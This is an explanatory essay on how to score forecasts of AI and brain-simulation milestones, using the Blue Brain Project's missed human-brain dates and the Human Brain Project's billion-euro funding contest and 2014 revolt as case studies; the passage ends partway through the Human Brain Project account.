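# What missed brain-simulation timelines teach about forecasting AI milestones

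## What it means to simulate a brain, and how to score a forecast about it

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some activity or output of a brain. Neuroscientists have long built such models of single cells and small circuits. Since 2005, several large projects have aimed to simulate entire brains, and their leaders have said publicly when they expected to succeed. Researchers in the neighbouring field of connectomics, which maps the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, have also promised results by specific dates. Some of these deadlines were missed and others were met.

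Many forecasts about brains have now reached their dates, and their record is useful to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), who rarely learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and they followed much the same pattern as non-experts' dates. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because experts judge best when they soon learn whether their guesses were right, and nobody had yet built a human-level AI.

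### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends signals through a longer fibre called the axon. It keeps a voltage across its membrane. When its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a pulse about a millisecond long, called a spike, travels down the axon. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input produces more spikes, not larger ones. Some neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Most neurons in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a common laboratory animal, seem to work this way.

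A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the first cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which pushes the second cell towards or away from its firing threshold. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and change how groups of neurons respond, sometimes for hours.

Synapses also change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives a popular summary of one rule for these changes: "Cells that fire together, wire together." The changes also depend on timing. Henry Markram, who later founded the Blue Brain Project, made his name among neuroscientists by varying the delay between the spikes of two neurons and observing how the synapse between them changed. Learning and memory depend heavily on plasticity, so a model with fixed synapses can at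 best simulate a brain that cannot learn.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. Neuron count alone is a poor measure of progress in brain simulation, because a large enough computer could hold 86 billion identical model neurons with random connections and still have little in common with a human brain except size. In a 2026 review, described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that the fidelity of a brain model depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure.

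### Simulation and emulation

Whether a model counts as a success depends on what it has to match. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation gives the same outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Whole brain emulation is emulation of an entire brain, usually a human one. Every emulation requires choosing a level of detail. For example, software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor, but not the physics of its circuits.

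Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who drew this distinction in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, also put it in symbols. Let a brain have a state $x$ that changes under a rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, and let a function $g$ turn the state into outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model with its own rule $F$ simulates the brain if its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's output $O(t)$, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same as the brain's rule $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model could follow a real brain exactly for long, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow. In practice, the model only has to stay within the range of behaviour that the original brain might have shown.

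Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Someone could train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on one person's diary. The model would learn the text's statistical patterns and could write new entries with the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it, and many different mechanisms could have produced the same text. A longer diary would improve the imitation but would still lack the memories that the diarist never wrote down.

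Models built from neurons can fail in the same way. If researchers adjust a network until its activity resembles a recording, or until a virtual body walks, the match shows only that the network can produce that output, as many other mechanisms could. Harder tests use situations that were not used in the fitting. For example, researchers can silence the same neuron in the animal and in the model and compare the results. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests and report that the field has no standard for them.

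Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. Maximilian Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls large language models "widely successful" brain simulations, which is correct under the definition and shows how little the term implies. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, used a question about "human brain simulation" as the headline of a May 2026 article that was mostly about emulation. Anyone scoring a forecast therefore has to check what the forecaster said the model would do, whichever term they used.

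### From tissue to a running model

Researchers have to measure a brain's causal processes before they can copy them. An emulation needs recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a model that uses both to simulate how that activity changes over time.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand cells at once. Calcium imaging, which uses proteins that glow when a neuron is active, can follow about a million cells in a mouse's cortex but is usually too slow to show separate spikes. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best efforts covered about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm.

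Mapping takes place after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its errors, a slow and costly step called proofreading. The finished map is called a connectome. Fixed tissue, unlike a living animal, can sit under a microscope for years. This is one reason Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever larger brains while recordings of the same brains stay patchy.

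The model comes last. Its simplest common unit is the point neuron, which has no shape. In a standard version the voltage $V$ obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_0) + R \sum_j w_j s_j(t)$$

where $s_j(t)$ is the signal arriving from neuron $j$, $w_j$ is the strength of that synapse, $V_0$ is the resting voltage, and $\tau$ and $R$ are constants of the cell. When $V$ reaches the threshold the neuron fires and $V$ drops back. A biophysically detailed neuron has a branching shape and separate equations for its ion channels, and so many more numbers to fill in.

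Wiring alone is not enough to fill in the equation. A connectome shows which of the $w_j$ differ from zero but gives only a rough idea of their size, because electron microscopy captures little about the transmitters and receptors that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Researchers therefore tune the unknown values until the model's activity fits the recordings, but many different settings often fit equally well. Experiments that alter the brain's activity, for instance by switching chosen neurons on with light, rule out some of these settings.

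### The minimum for an emulation

There is no official list of what a model must contain to count as a brain emulation, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* acknowledges. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), proposes a minimum standard called the "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover roughly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include a diversity of cell types, use point neurons or something more detailed, and run at the timescale of spikes. A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate. Its predictions may still match the animal poorly, so that match has to be measured separately.

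Schons, who led the survey, uses a stricter working standard in his guide for general readers, and he judges that no existing model is fully biologically accurate.

| Property | Minimum of Zanichelli and colleagues | Stricter standard of Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Roughly all neurons in the brain | Whole brain, in a virtual body |
| Wiring | Accurate map of the synapses | Verified map from actual tissue |
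| Cell types | Diversity of types | Diverse neurons and non-neural cells |
| Model neuron | Point neuron or better | Detailed neuron with several compartments |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds or less |
| Plasticity | No requirement | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | No requirement | Interacting systems with feedback |

The empty requirements for plasticity and neuromodulators are a large concession. A model could pass the minimum and never learn anything.

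"Whole brain" also needs a numerical threshold. In the survey's text, a model counts as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the target brain, while the later website's threshold is 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. The choice affects how we classify Philip Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model of the fruit fly brain. By Schons's account, it has a little over 127,000 neurons, or about 91 per cent of the fly's 140,000, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The 90 per cent rule is fairer to apply to old promises, because it is more lenient and the people who made them had seen neither rule.

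### What makes a forecast scorable

A milestone is a stated achievement with a date. A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether someone has reached it. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the public forecasting website Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, think through edge cases and apply the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, under which a person who really saw the future should be able to say for certain whether the event had happened. Metaculus expects some questions to fail, including whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". "A computer will simulate a mouse brain by 2020" would also fail, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how many neurons, with what wiring, at what speed, and checked against what.

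Even people who want a clean answer can fail to define their terms clearly enough to get one. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling, or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

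Speeches and press releases seldom carry a resolution criterion, so whoever scores them must supply one afterwards, with the outcome already in view. Armstrong and Sotala advise extracting the part of a claim that someone can check, and they warn against inflating a claim one dislikes or shrinking one that one favours. The best protection is to ask the same things of every case, including the ones that turned out well:

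- who made the claim, when, and to whom;
- the exact wording and the date promised;
- what existed on that date, and what exists now, in December 2026;
- whether the claim was a prediction, a funding proposal or a statement of vision.

Checking a forecast both at its promised date and today separates a late result from one that still hasn't happened. The forecast's wording also matters, because "we will", "we could" and "we aim to" are different commitments, and a headline can present any of them as a promise.

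The last entry on the list affects how harshly to judge a miss. A prediction fails if the predicted event does not happen. A funding proposal is closer to what Armstrong and Sotala call a plan, a claim that taking certain steps will achieve a goal. We learn a good deal about the plan from a missed date if the funders paid in full, but little if they refused. A statement of vision describes a goal, and it cannot be late unless it includes a date. If it does include one, it is also a prediction, whatever its purpose.

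One outcome is rarely enough to judge a forecast given as a probability. An event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten, so one miss is only weak evidence against a 70 per cent forecast. Checking whether the percentages were accurate would take many such forecasts, more than a handful of brain projects can provide.

### Reference classes and two kinds of milestone

Past scores inform a new forecast through a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a procedure that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003, called the outside view. The planner collects similar projects, works out the spread of their results (such as how late they ran) and compares the new project with that spread. Conventional planning takes the inside view, which estimates how the work will go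 from the details of the project itself. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended adding the outside view to traditional methods in 2005 and thought it especially useful for non-routine projects.

The weak point is deciding what counts as similar. A forecaster could class a plan to map a mouse brain with genome sequencing or with early promises of thinking machines, and the two choices would suggest very different dates. Armstrong and Sotala cite Ray Kurzweil, who observed that transistors, hard drives and networks had all improved exponentially, put AI in the same category, and concluded that AI would too. His conclusion depended almost entirely on the choice of category.

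For brain projects, the most important distinction is between scaling-bound and understanding-bound milestones. A scaling-bound milestone can be reached with known methods, given enough money, machines and time. An understanding-bound milestone also requires a discovery about how something works, and we can't predict the date of a discovery by extending a trend. This distinction follows Armstrong and Sotala's between grind and insight. People forecast grind tolerably well. For example, announced release dates for video games are often optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making the games involves a lot of creative work. To illustrate insight, Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would estimate the time to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, because insight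 is so hard to predict. If AI becomes able to produce insights given enough computing time, some milestones that are understanding-bound today will become scaling-bound.

Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster had made a good case that grind was enough. In 2012 they thought whole brain emulation was one of the few fields where someone had made that case. Thirteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list two problems as unsolved: which biological details an emulation needs, and how to infer what a neuron does from its structure. Both look like gaps in understanding. A single project can therefore have some milestones that need only grind and others that need a new idea. For example, mapping a brain may take only microscopes and money, while building a working model of it may depend on an idea no one has had yet.

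These labels have to rest on what people knew when they made the forecast. Anyone can call a milestone understanding-bound once it has failed, so a label assigned afterward explains nothing. A workable check is whether somebody had already done the same thing on a smaller scale, by the same method, before the forecast.

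## The Blue Brain Project and the promise of a human brain by 2019

From 2005 to 2024, the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme, built detailed computer models of brain tissue. Henry Markram founded and directed it at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). The project used an IBM supercomputer and began by modelling a small cylinder of cortex from a young rat, containing about 10,000 neurons. Markram's eventual goal was to model the human brain, and in 2009 he set 2019 as the date for doing so.

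### The ten-year claim

Markram announced the 2019 target at TEDGlobal in Oxford on 22 July 2009. In his talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), he said the mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. His team had finished a proof of concept on a small part of the rodent brain and was scaling it up. He ended by saying he hoped the audience was at least partly convinced that building a brain was not impossible. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if the project succeeded, his team would send a hologram to TED in ten years to talk to the audience.

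This is a little softer than most retellings, because Markram said "can" and attached an "if" to the hologram. But he set no other conditions. He did not mention a budget or say that any data were missing, and apart from the hologram, which may have been a joke, he did not say what the model would have to do to count as a human brain. The claim failed on any reasonable reading, so the lack of a criterion hardly matters for scoring it. Exactly ten years after the talk, the science writer Ed Yong wrote, "He did not succeed," in an article excerpted in Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019).

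The claim spread quickly, and people soon dropped the "can". New Atlas reported Markram's enthusiasm for a "synthetic human brain". The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung later wrote that Markram had "promised" a human brain simulation, in a sound bite that went around the world. Noah Hutton, a young film-maker, took the date literally enough to film the project for a decade. In the resulting documentary, *In Silico* (Hutton, 2021), he asks Eilif Muller, who ran simulations for Blue Brain, about the deadline. Muller recalls Markram saying "if you give me enough money". Hutton doesn't remember any mention of money in the talk, and the transcript contains none.

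Markram did add that condition seven months later, when he told Kushner (2010), in *The Man Who Builds Brains*, that a model of the human brain would be technologically possible within ten years and that "the only limitation is funding". He also expected a model of a whole rat brain in three years.

In May 2006, he had told an audience at Boston University that the project would probably "outlive all of us" and might not be finished in their lifetime, according to the university's *Mind over matter*. He expected the first rat column to take up to two more years, and the team finished it in that time. Over the same three years, his estimate for the human brain fell from more than a lifetime to a decade.

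### The ladder of planned models

Markram (2012) published the most precise version of the plan in *Scientific American* in June 2012. The article included a chart of five models, each to be made of many copies of the one before it.

| Date | Model | Size on the chart | Neurons implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Single neuron | One cell | 1 |
| 2008 | Cortical column | 10,000 neurons | 10,000 |
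| 2011 | Cortical mesocircuit | 100 columns | 1 million |
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain | 100 mesocircuits | 100 million |
| 2023 | Complete human brain | 1,000 rodent brains | 100 billion |

These are round numbers. Elsewhere in the article, Markram says a rat brain has 200 million neurons and a human brain has 89 billion, which makes the last step a factor of about 445 rather than 1,000. Only the last two rows were forecasts, since the other dates had already passed.

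By then the projected date for simulating a human brain had moved from 2019 to 2023. Markram had given the later date in *Simulating the Brain*, his June 2011 keynote at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg. He said the work would need roughly an exaflop, or $10^{18}$ operations a second. According to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011), he called 2023 realistic only if funding and computing developed as anticipated. The chart in the 2012 article puts a complete human brain in 2023, but the text says that scientists could be running the "first simulations" of one by the end of the decade.

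The chart was headed "More Computer = More Brain", and its axes were computing speed and memory, with none for biological data. That omission makes sense if the cortex is one small circuit repeated many times, as Markram believed. He wrote that evolution had found an efficient design in the column and repeated it until the skull was full. On that view, a team that had worked out the column's design would mostly need a bigger computer to simulate the rest of the cortex.

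A simulation of a complete rodent brain, however, would also have to include regions outside the cortex. Markram had told Kushner that he chose the neocortex partly because it was more orderly, and so easier to model, than regions such as the brain stem, where the neurons come in "all kinds of shapes".

### How Blue Brain built a model

Researchers began by cutting living slices from the brains of two-week-old rats. The slices stay in good condition for a day or two. In a technique called patch clamping, the researchers pressed the tip of a fine glass pipette against a neuron's membrane and recorded the cell's electrical responses. They also traced the cell's branches in three dimensions. They used data from many such cells to compile a catalogue of neuron types, classed by shape and electrical behaviour.

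The next step was to turn each type into equations. Software divided a model neuron into hundreds of short compartments, each with its own voltage. In simplified form, the voltage $V_i$ of compartment $i$ obeys

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -\sum_k g_{ik}\,p_{ik}\,(V_i - E_k) + \sum_j \frac{V_j - V_i}{R_{ij}} + I_i$$

The first sum is the current through the ion channels. For each channel type $k$, $g_{ik}$ is the channels' maximum conductance, $p_{ik}$ is the fraction of it in use at that moment, and $E_k$ is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments across a resistance $R_{ij}$. $I_i$ is the current from synapses, and $C_i$ is the compartment's capacity to store charge. Researchers cannot read the number of channels of each type in each compartment directly from the recordings, so software tries many values of $g_{ik}$ until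 the model cell fires like the real one. In 2005, modelling a single neuron this way was a three-year doctoral project. Markram counts the automation of this step in 2007 as Blue Brain's first milestone.

The team then placed the cells in a cylinder about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall, following the cell types and proportions it had worked out for each of the cortex's six layers.

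Up to this point the model rested largely on measurements. The wiring did not, because nobody had mapped the synapses of a cortical column. Blue Brain inferred them from the shapes of the cells. When software packs thousands of branching neurons into a small space, their branches meet at millions of points, and a synapse could form at any of them. Seung, in the book excerpt that Scientific American published, identifies the principle as Peters' Rule, under which each meeting point becomes a synapse with some fixed probability, like the toss of a biased coin. If the branches of two neurons meet at $n$ points and each point becomes a synapse with probability $q$, the chance that the two are connected at all is

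$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

For example, with five meeting points and a probability of 0.2 for each, the chance of a connection is about 67 per cent. A rule like this can give a realistic number of connections between two types of neuron, but it can't be used to determine whether one particular neuron in a real rat connects to another.

In 2012 Markram openly agreed with his critics that the full web of connections was beyond measurement, and said this was why he did not intend to measure all of it. Sean Hill, a senior member of the project, told Vice's *Behold a Virtual Slice of Rat Brain* that measuring everything with an electron microscope would produce an enormous amount of data. Markram bet that the brain's parts constrain one another so tightly that researchers could infer the rest from a few measurements. He told Kushner that data for 5 or 10 per cent of the biology begin to constrain "almost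 everything else". In *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, Fan and Markram (2019) made the central question of their field how little researchers can measure and still reconstruct a brain.

The last step was to run the model and compare it with experiments. In 2008 the team gave the virtual column a simulated electrical pulse. Spikes spread between the layers and oscillated, and the activity continued for a while after the pulse ended. In one early large run that Muller describes in Hutton's film, four seconds of brain activity took eight hours to compute, 7,200 times as long as in a real brain. The team rechecked its data and rules where the results disagreed with experiments, and added more detail or more tissue where they agreed.

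### Seung's objection

Seung, who studied connectomes, criticized how the project inferred the wiring. He said that Markram deserved credit for the realism of the model neurons. But researchers had already found violations of Peters' Rule, and Seung suspected that it was still accepted only because so few connections had been mapped. If the connections were wrong, the simulation would be wrong, however good its cells were. In Hutton's film, Jeff Lichtman, another connectomics researcher, asks how anyone could get the wiring exactly right without first looking at how one or two real cortical neurons are wired.

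Seung also complained that Blue Brain had no criterion for success. A finished simulation of a human brain could take a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, but that test is useless until the work is nearly done. In the film, Seung asks Hutton how anybody would have known that the simulated activity was wrong if it had looked different. He wanted milestones that could show whether the project was heading in the right direction, and he thought they were "completely missing".

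Markram's partial answer was that gamma oscillation, a rhythm found in real brains, had appeared in the model although nobody had built it in. He told Kushner that as the model gained biological detail, it could have drifted away from real behaviour or failed to work, but it did neither. This is some evidence that the model's parts were reasonable, but different wiring could have produced a similar rhythm.

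Behaviour would have been a harder test. According to Hutton, Blue Brain spent years trying to connect its simulated cortex to a virtual rodent body that might eventually find its way through a maze, but made slow progress. Instead, the project published a comparison of simulated and real electrical activity.

### What the project delivered

That paper came out in *Cell* in October 2015, ten years after the project began. Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* reported that the paper described about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand. More than 80 researchers had worked on it. The model left out plasticity, blood vessels and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Markram said that simulated whisker movements produced the same results as real experiments, and he called the model a first, imperfect draft.

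Other neuroscientists disagreed about its value. Cori Bargmann called it a tour de force but thought such simulations were in their infancy. Chris Eliasmith, whose group had built a model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons, said the complexity of the Blue Brain model "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured". Both could be right, since building a detailed circuit is a technical achievement even if it explains nothing new.

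In 2024, *eLife* published Blue Brain's much larger model of the rat somatosensory cortex, the region that processes touch. *Modeling and Simulation of Neocortical Micro- and Mesocircuitry. Part I* (Reimann et al., 2024) describes 4.2 million neurons connected by 14.2 billion synapses. The table compares the project's rat models with whole brains, using Markram's figure of 200 million neurons for a rat and the usual 86 billion for a human.

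| Model | Neurons | Share of a rat brain | Share of a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column, 2008 | 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00001% |
| *Cell* model, 2015 | 31,000 | 0.016% | 0.00004% |
| Somatosensory cortex, 2024 | 4.2 million | 2.1% | 0.005% |

Between the two papers, the published models grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, whereas the ladder had required about 4.6 a year between 2008 and 2014. The largest rat model also fell far short of a human brain in synapses. Its 14.2 billion are about 0.014 per cent of the 100 trillion that Markram attributed to the human brain in 2012, and about 0.0014 per cent of the thousand trillion he gave in 2011.

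Meanwhile the project had turned from the rat to the mouse, whose brain has about a third as many neurons. In 2018 it released an atlas of cell positions throughout the mouse brain. A year later it published predicted wiring for the whole mouse neocortex, with about 11 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The paper's title calls the result a "null model", a baseline that respects the known constraints and is otherwise random. Researchers use a null model to find where real wiring differs from chance, so the term implies much less than a copy of a mouse's cortex.

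The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024. Shortly before, its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defined success as overcoming "most of the major obstacles" to semi-automated reconstruction of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. The project still aimed to deliver a reference model of the whole mouse brain, with most regions in detail and less-understood ones simplified. Its final list, *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, includes 14 achievements with supporting papers. The closest to a whole brain is a 2024 preprint on generating a brain-wide connectome from artificial nerve fibres. None of the titles describes a running simulation of an entire mouse brain.

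| Rung | Planned date | What happened | Slip by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 2008 | Built on time; journal paper in 2015 | None for the model, 7 years for the paper |
| Circuit of 1 million neurons | 2011 | Markram reported one in 2011; a journal paper on a larger rat circuit followed in 2024 | None by his account, 13 years for the paper |
| Whole rodent brain | 2014 | About 2% of a rat brain; methods and a planned reference model for the mouse | 12 years and still open for the rat; at least 10 for the mouse |
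| Human brain | 2023, or 2019 in the TED talk | First draft of one part | 3 or 7 years, and still open |

Other groups have not simulated a whole human brain either. Even the large simulation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) covers only the mouse cortex.

The delays get longer as the models get bigger, and the early milestones look much better if we accept the project's own claims than if we count only published models that other scientists could examine. The column is the clearest success, because Markram gave a date for a well-defined piece of tissue and met it.

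### Markram's reply

In *The Markram Interviews Part Three* (2020), Mackenzie asked Markram whether he had failed. Markram acknowledged that the brain was not complete but said the project had passed most of its key milestones. He described his public statements as "more vision statements" and said the media's version of the goal was quite different from the scientific goals in the grants. He said those goals specified how detailed each reconstruction would be and how the team would test it, and that independent scientists regularly checked progress.

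Much of this is true. Blue Brain Project (2022) describes a four-year roadmap with specific milestones, and the Swiss government kept renewing its support after outside reviews. Markram told Mackenzie that the project had passed ten milestones. Most are methods or pieces of tissue, such as an algorithm for growing realistic neuron shapes, and none is a human brain, which he said was "not yet on the Blue Brain's roadmap". A reviewer who judged the project by these goals could reasonably have approved it while the ten-year claim was failing. But the list is weak evidence of good forecasting, because Markram gave it after the fact and it includes only milestones already passed. We would also need the original dates to score the grant forecasts.

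The reply explains the public claims less well. The ten-year figure came from Markram himself, who gave it on stage, repeated it to Kushner, and then gave a new date to supercomputing specialists. The 2012 chart accompanied an article under his own name, which also described a complete simulation of the human brain as the goal of the Human Brain Project. The project was then competing for up to €1 billion of European money, so the vision was also part of a public case for funding. In *Seven challenges for neuroscience*, Markram (2013) told his colleagues that they had to set goals the public could share and then "deliver on our promises".

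He also seems to have believed the dates. In 2014, when critics were openly opposing him, he told Hutton that anyone who doubted a detailed reconstruction of the mouse brain within four years had their head in the sand. He said the human brain would be "the same", but that he had to tone down the message. If the dates had been only a vision for the public, we would expect him to be more cautious in conversation, but he was less cautious with Hutton.

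He also told Mackenzie that an ambitious timeline is useful because it forces people to examine what it would take to reach the goal. Near the end of the film, he and his colleagues discuss whether to talk about 2030 or 2050, and one of them suggests 2040 as "a good compromise for everybody". A date chosen this way may help a team plan or inspire an audience, but it is not an estimate of when something will happen, and listeners cannot tell it apart from one.

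Markram told Kushner that simulating a human brain would cost far more than the Human Genome Project, with perhaps a billion dollars for computers alone. The Swiss government gave Blue Brain about 20 million francs a year from 2011, according to an interview introduction reposted by Alterozoom. If that sum stayed the same, the total by 2024 was about 280 million francs. On these figures, Blue Brain never had the budget its director thought necessary, so the missed date is only weak evidence against the plan.

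The rat brain is a better test because it needed far less computing power. In 2012 Markram wrote that a petaflop computer, a thousand times slower than an exaflop one, was enough to model all 200 million neurons at the level of cells. He added that such machines already existed. The project ran for another twelve years and modelled about 2 per cent of those neurons. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who reviewed Blue Brain for the Swiss government, tells Hutton that the team was beginning to master the technology but making the models authentic would be more difficult.

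Markram's own explanation in 2020 was mainly that neuroscientists around the world had been slower than he expected to share their measurements in common formats. In 2012 he had written that much of the necessary data already existed and was just hard to access. This assumption mattered more than the speed of computers. The small-scale success of the 2008 column had made the later stages look like a matter of scaling up. But the column drew on some fifteen years of measurements of the rat neocortex, much of it from Markram's own laboratory. When the team moved on to the connections of the whole mouse neocortex, he described the data as "very sparse", and a larger computer could not supply the missing measurements.

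## The Human Brain Project and the incentives of a billion-euro contest

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. Markram founded it while directing Blue Brain, and more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions took part. The European Union (EU) funded it through a competition that chose two large technology projects to support for a decade. Markram's team was one of the winners, with a plan to simulate the human brain.

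### How the competition worked

In July 2010, the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year projects, which it called flagships, that would cost about €1 billion each and combine several disciplines. Six finalists received money to develop their plans. Bernard (2021) recalls in *The Beauty and the Beast* that Markram's rivals included teams proposing individualised medicine and robot companions for citizens.

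The Commission's documents called for "a visionary goal" and a grand challenge in science and technology. Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, neuroscientists who joined the project early and later criticized it, wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that the selection criteria included scientific vision, impact on society and the size of the scientific community involved. An applicant therefore had to recruit many laboratories before winning any funding, and needed a goal broad enough to cover all of them. Markram's bid initially listed more than 240 laboratories.

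The Commission intended to pay only about half of each €1 billion prize. Scientists who wanted to join later would have to raise the other half from national agencies and private funders, and the project's leaders would then decide whom to admit.

Such a contest would favour one large vision over many modest ones for several reasons. The judges had to compare proposals on brains, robots and graphene, which shared no technical measure, so the size of each ambition was one of the few things they could compare. The money also came in two grants, each far too large for a careful five-year study of one brain region. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, adds that politicians and central administrations like megaprojects led by a few charismatic scientists. In his view, a bold image such as the digital brain attracts the public and investors, and is also vague enough to shield officials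 from blame if the project misses its goals.

### One cell or a whole brain by 2020

Markram's June 2012 article in *Scientific American* appeared while the six finalists were still competing. He called the award a "glittering prize" and told readers when the Commission would announce the winners. He wrote that a simulated brain would help with three problems: brain diseases affected 180 million people in Europe, drug companies were not investing in new treatments, and computers would soon need unaffordable amounts of energy.

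The article's summary box said that by 2020 digital brains "may be able to represent the inner workings of" either "a single brain cell or even the whole brain". By Markram's own count of human neurons, the two differ by a factor of 89 billion. His chart of planned models put a single-neuron model in 2005, so on a plain reading the lower end of the prediction had come true seven years before the article appeared. The word "may" also meant that the prediction could hardly turn out false.

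Read more charitably, the box may have meant that a computer of 2020 could represent either one cell in molecular detail or a whole brain more coarsely. The article distinguishes levels of detail, and Markram warned that even an exaflop computer could not simulate a human brain molecule by molecule. Magazine editors often write such boxes, so the wording may not be Markram's. But a reader who saw only the box would have remembered it as a forecast of whole-brain simulation by 2020.

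In the article itself, Markram made bolder predictions, with first simulations by the end of the decade and a complete brain in 2023. He was also more careful than in his 2009 talk, because he now proposed some tests, though he gave no dates for them. A model of a newborn's brain would have to grasp the numbers 1, 2 and 3 but no higher ones, as babies do. The "litmus test" would be to connect the virtual brain to a virtual body in a realistic environment, and only then could anyone judge whether it was intelligent.

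Markram was more modest when he spoke to scientists. *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021) quotes a 2011 interview with the journal *Science* in which he said he was building a facility for making brain models, and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. He compared it to a hospital scanner that researchers would book for half a day.

### From selection to revolt

The Commission chose the Human Brain Project and the graphene project in January 2013. According to Frégnac, the contract that followed differed considerably from the winning bid, with more emphasis on databases and supercomputers and less on brain science. The grant record on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, gave the project 36 months to deploy first versions of six computing platforms for purposes such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics. The record gave no date for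 the project's goal of "ultimately" emulating the brain's computational capabilities.

Some theorists had already fallen out with Markram in 2011 over the project's plan. As a result, two important groups of theoretical neuroscientists, the Bernstein centres in Germany and the Gatsby unit in London, withdrew before the project started.

A bigger break came at a meeting in Paris in March 2014. The project's three directors (Markram, the physicist Karlheinz Meier and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak) forced through a decision to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and perception. Alain Destexhe, a founding member who hosted the meeting, writes in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) that they did so against the wishes of nearly half the project. He says their reasons are still obscure. The 18 principal investigators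 of the cognitive programme resigned.

On 7 July 2014, neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter coordinated by Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget. The signatories complained of the Human Brain Project's shifting goals and opaque leadership, asked for an independent review, and threatened to stay out of the partner projects that were supposed to bring in half the money. More than 150 scientists signed at first, and the total later passed 800.

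Frégnac and Laurent published their critique two months later. They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis, and the project had neither a detailed map of the brain's connections nor any biological hypotheses to test. They thought its goals now looked like "a costly expansion of the Blue Brain Project". Supporters replied that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles. They also asked why the Commission had given nearly all the power over such a large sum to one institution and three people, two of them professors there. The graphene project, whose leaders shared power among all its sub-projects, had attracted little controversy.

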